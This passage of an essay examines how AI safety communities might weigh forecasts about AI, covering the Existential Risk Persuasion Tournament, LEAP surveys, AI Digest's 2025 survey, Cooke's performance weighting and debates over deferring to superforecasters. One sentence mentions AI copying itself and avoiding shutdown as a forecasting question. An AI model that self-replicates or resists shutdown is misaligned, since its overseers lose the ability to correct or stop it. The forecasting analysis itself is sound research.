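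This addresses a weakness of karma, which gives most power to people who have already pleased the majority. A hands-on user's report would also be more convincing if both worried and sceptical members accepted it. But both groups can share a mistake, and a true claim may fail because one side refuses to accept it. The method would probably work better for a report of what a model did than for an estimate of extinction risk, on which the two groups are almost certain to disagree.

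The model also needs enough active members from each side. If few sceptics use a forum, the main division the model detects among raters may concern something else, such as how to run the community. Agreement across that division would be weak evidence that the forum's shared beliefs about AI are correct.

The forums could test any of these systems on their own records. They could collect old comments that made claims people can now check, then recalculate each comment's agreement score using equal weights, the present weights, and weights based on each voter's forecasting record. The best system would most often give true claims higher scores than false ones.

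## Track records in forecasting

Forecasters earn a good record only by being right, whereas forum karma depends on what other members like. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. Since 2022, researchers have asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about AI. Superforecasters are generalists selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Philip Tetlock found in a 2005 study that political experts forecast poorly. He later helped identify superforecasters through tournaments with questions mostly about world politics over the coming months. Skill at those questions may or may not carry over to AI.

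### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of the two groups on threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 169 participants as superforecasters and experts in subjects relevant to existential risk, with roughly half from each group.

Participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone forecast again after another round of debate. This order gave the organisers independent opinions before anyone could defer to others. According to a post on the EA Forum, the incentives rewarded accurate predictions and explanations that made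 other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and 2.1 percent. The two groups' estimates hardly converged after months of argument.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

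The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three outcomes are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

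| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios under Bayes' rule, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on language models improving faster than most people expected. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

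The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Expecting slow change seems to have made the superforecasters more accurate here but less accurate on AI.

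Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant ranked 98th out of 100.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Judging someone's record therefore requires checking whether these rules would have done as well.

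Using the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individuals, a much bigger gain than choosing one group over the other, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a larger study that also supports pooling. Across about a million resolved questions and contracts, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

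### Why short-run accuracy says little about extinction

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

The best forecasters disagreed about extinction from AI in much the same way as the whole group, so a reader can't use the record in the most obvious way, by siding with the most accurate. If the most accurate quarter had clustered around 3 percent and the least accurate around 0.4 percent, a reader would have had a reason to prefer the higher figure.

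Forecasting skill may still carry over despite this result. A participant's score on 38 questions, several of them about the same trend, is a rough measure of skill and can hide a real correlation. The participants were also far better than the public to begin with, which leaves less variation to detect. But better data may be hard to get. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already described the subject as one with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

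In a 2023 follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues searched for such proxies. They brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, the groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

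One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expect the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

The two groups agreed on much of what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives the risk once such AI exists, which is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the worried group. They disagreed about the later steps, including how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop hostile goals, and how well society would respond. Predicting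 every benchmark score correctly for five years would not show skill at forecasting these later steps.

### LEAP's newer forecasts

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to map what different groups believe about AI and why. The panel started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

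In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. Some panellists gave low figures because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a low forecast did not always reflect a low opinion of AI's abilities.

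All categories of expert, including computer scientists and people working in industry, gave similar answers, as did superforecasters and the public. Opinions varied much more within the expert group than between these groups. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, while the least optimistic quarter gave 10 percent or less.

AI nearly reached the level of one of the panel's later forecasts before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The baseline was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR reported that Anthropic's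 Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In the same survey, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. They thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They expected human-level AI in 2047, while the experts expected it in 2050. People who still discount superforecasters as always underestimating AI are relying on their views from 2022.

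The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about harm. Superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance, and experts 62 percent, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

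The panel's first report gave a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that this figure was the chance that the slow scenario would fit reality better than the other two scenarios. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

### The biological-risk forecasts

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. In this study, 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated how advances in AI would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The typical expert thought the risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

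Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests showed that a model had reached it in early 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate already applied, at least before allowing for any new safeguards.

The study showed that they were wrong about when AI would gain the ability, but it didn't test their estimate of how much danger the ability would add, and nobody knows whether that estimate was right. Their knowledge of biology is more relevant to estimating the danger than to predicting the timing, so their mistake about AI is a weak reason to ignore their estimate.

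### AI Digest's yearly survey

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, came closer to testing AI safety communities. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of the year. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI leading to something as bad as extinction. Of the 73 percent who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

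The Epoch AI article *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
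| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were accurate about benchmarks but much less so about what AI did in the world. Even people who expected fast progress underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI suggests that an outdated starting figure caused part of the error, but the forecast would still have been far too low with a corrected one.

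The respondents did no better on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 percent for the autonomy rating, and 30 percent for the rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77 percent of the ranges did, which is good calibration overall. The share varied by subject, from 87 percent for software repairs to 58 percent for revenue.

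As in the tournament, people's long-run beliefs did not predict how accurate their forecasts were. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

Several well-known members of AI safety communities did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Three people chosen in advance would all finish in the top tenth by luck alone about one time in a thousand. The staff's result is less remarkable than that because these three were the ones who agreed to publish their names, and a colleague of theirs had chosen the scoring method and decided how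 the questions resolved.

Nobody seems to have published accuracy scores that compare lab staff, academics and hands-on users of AI. AI Digest splits its results by people's timelines, and the tournament separates superforecasters from experts. LEAP is better placed to make this comparison because it records what kind of expert each panellist is. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to find out what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics. Asking panellists how many hours a week they use AI would also help.

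### Weighting people by measured accuracy

Using the formula for ideal vote weights requires knowing how often each person is right. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to measure something similar for small panels of experts. Each expert answers the questions that matter, plus calibration questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

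For each quantity, the expert gives three values: a low one they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, about one of every 20 answers should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

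Cooke's method then calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. An overconfident expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores less than 0.00001. The expert's weight is:

weight = calibration score × information score

Narrower ranges get a higher information score, so an expert can't earn a large weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain almost anything. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, although their answers to the calibration questions still count as data about them.

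In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies. They used some of the calibration questions to set the weights and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The performance-weighted forecasts were much more precise than the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was testing his own method, though scoring it on questions that weren't used to set the weights is a fair safeguard.

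Selection also makes a large difference among AI forecasters. In a summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots scored only 0.26 points per question below ten professional human forecasters, a gap that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks AI is close to competing with the best human forecasters, after judging a year earlier that it could not.

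AI safety communities could use Cooke's method for claims about the next few years, with questions about benchmarks, revenue and security incidents as calibration. AI Digest's seven numerical questions are too few to weight anyone reliably, but several years of surveys would be enough. The method suits forecasts of extinction much less well, because no calibration question resembles extinction. In the 2022 tournament, weighting participants by short-run accuracy would probably have barely changed the estimate of extinction risk, since accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views.

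### The claim that AI safety people have been right

Many members think their communities have earned trust by taking AI seriously years before others did. A former Vox journalist made this case on the EA Forum in 2026. In 2015, he had attended an effective altruism conference and written that a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement. He now considered this plainly wrong. People he had met at the conference had gone on to found research fields and shape leading AI models, and he trusted this group "much, much more" than before.

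He also said he had been misled by assuming that if AI were about to transform the world, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in trying. One reader who had dismissed a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 as ludicrously optimistic now thought the community had, if anything, been too cautious about the pace.

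Selective memory is a serious problem for this argument. Suppose 20 movements each believe that their technology will transform the world, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being right. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be right (1 − 0.95²⁰), and its members will seem prescient even if they had no more insight than the rest. The journalist himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists with a poor record.

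People also remember successful predictions better than failed ones. *2025 in AI predictions* grades named people's forecasts, including the ones that were wrong. One person predicted that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, by the end of 2025, but a leading model had reached only 37.2 percent. Confident early predictions of a sudden take-off would belong in the record too.

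The early warnings were also often vague. By the journalist's account, the people he met in 2015 shared an "openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important". They deserve credit for that, since most experts were not open to it, but the claim that AI could prove hugely important has no date and is almost impossible to prove wrong. Someone could have made it whether they thought AI had a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of transforming the world.

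AI Digest's survey partly answers both objections, because respondents gave numerical forecasts before anyone knew the results. It supports trusting these communities on how fast models will improve over a year, but it doesn't test whether they are right about the danger. Some readers of the journalist's post doubted that the communities' work had made AI any safer. The journalist accepted that the communities could be right about AI's importance and still be wrong about how dangerous it is. He still doubts predictions of 30 percent yearly economic growth, but no longer dismisses them.

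### Whether to defer to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who came 16th in AI Digest's survey and works at the AI Futures Project, argues that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. He lists four good reasons to defer to people. They may have a record of success in the exact field in question, or come from a field like mathematics that reliably selects people for being right. They may also keep making arguments that the listener can check and finds convincing, or be honest and much more intelligent than the listener.

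Larsen thinks superforecasters fail all four tests on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and being good at predicting elections or wars doesn't seem to help with AI. They are also selected much less rigorously than mathematicians. Those he has met were reasonable but knew little about AI, and relied on arguments such as that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thinks a superintelligent AI would be more like a new species than a new technology. A former employee of a forecasting website agreed, saying that many skilled forecasters were barely aware of the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

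That description does not fit the superforecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics remained unconvinced. Some superforecasters also argue, reasonably, that new AI abilities can be slow to have an impact. One, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because new abilities still have to get past local regulators.

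The best reply to Larsen is that nobody has the kind of record he asks for. Extinction risk depends on technology, regulation and how quickly people adopt AI, and no group has a proven record in forecasting all three. One commenter who made this point added that the lack of a clear expert does not make one's own opinion more reliable. The commenter also thought it partly circular to dismiss superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI when the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning about AI. Larsen replied that judging people by their arguments always means relying partly on one's own view.

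The commenter accepted that the missed benchmarks count against superforecasters, but wanted somebody to work out by how much. The 2022 tournament allows a rough calculation. A reader who trusts the experts and the superforecasters equally would average their estimates of extinction from AI, 3 percent and 0.38 percent, and get 1.7 percent. If the AI results favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, the weighted average is 2.3 percent. If they favour them by 65 to 1, as they would if all four results were independent, it is 3.0 percent. Both adjustments assume that skill at predicting benchmarks carries over fully to predicting extinction, which the tournament gave no reason to believe. Even if it does, the superforecasters' poor record on AI raises the estimate by little more than one percentage point, leaving it far below the 20 percent that the worried group gave in 2023 for a slightly broader catastrophe.
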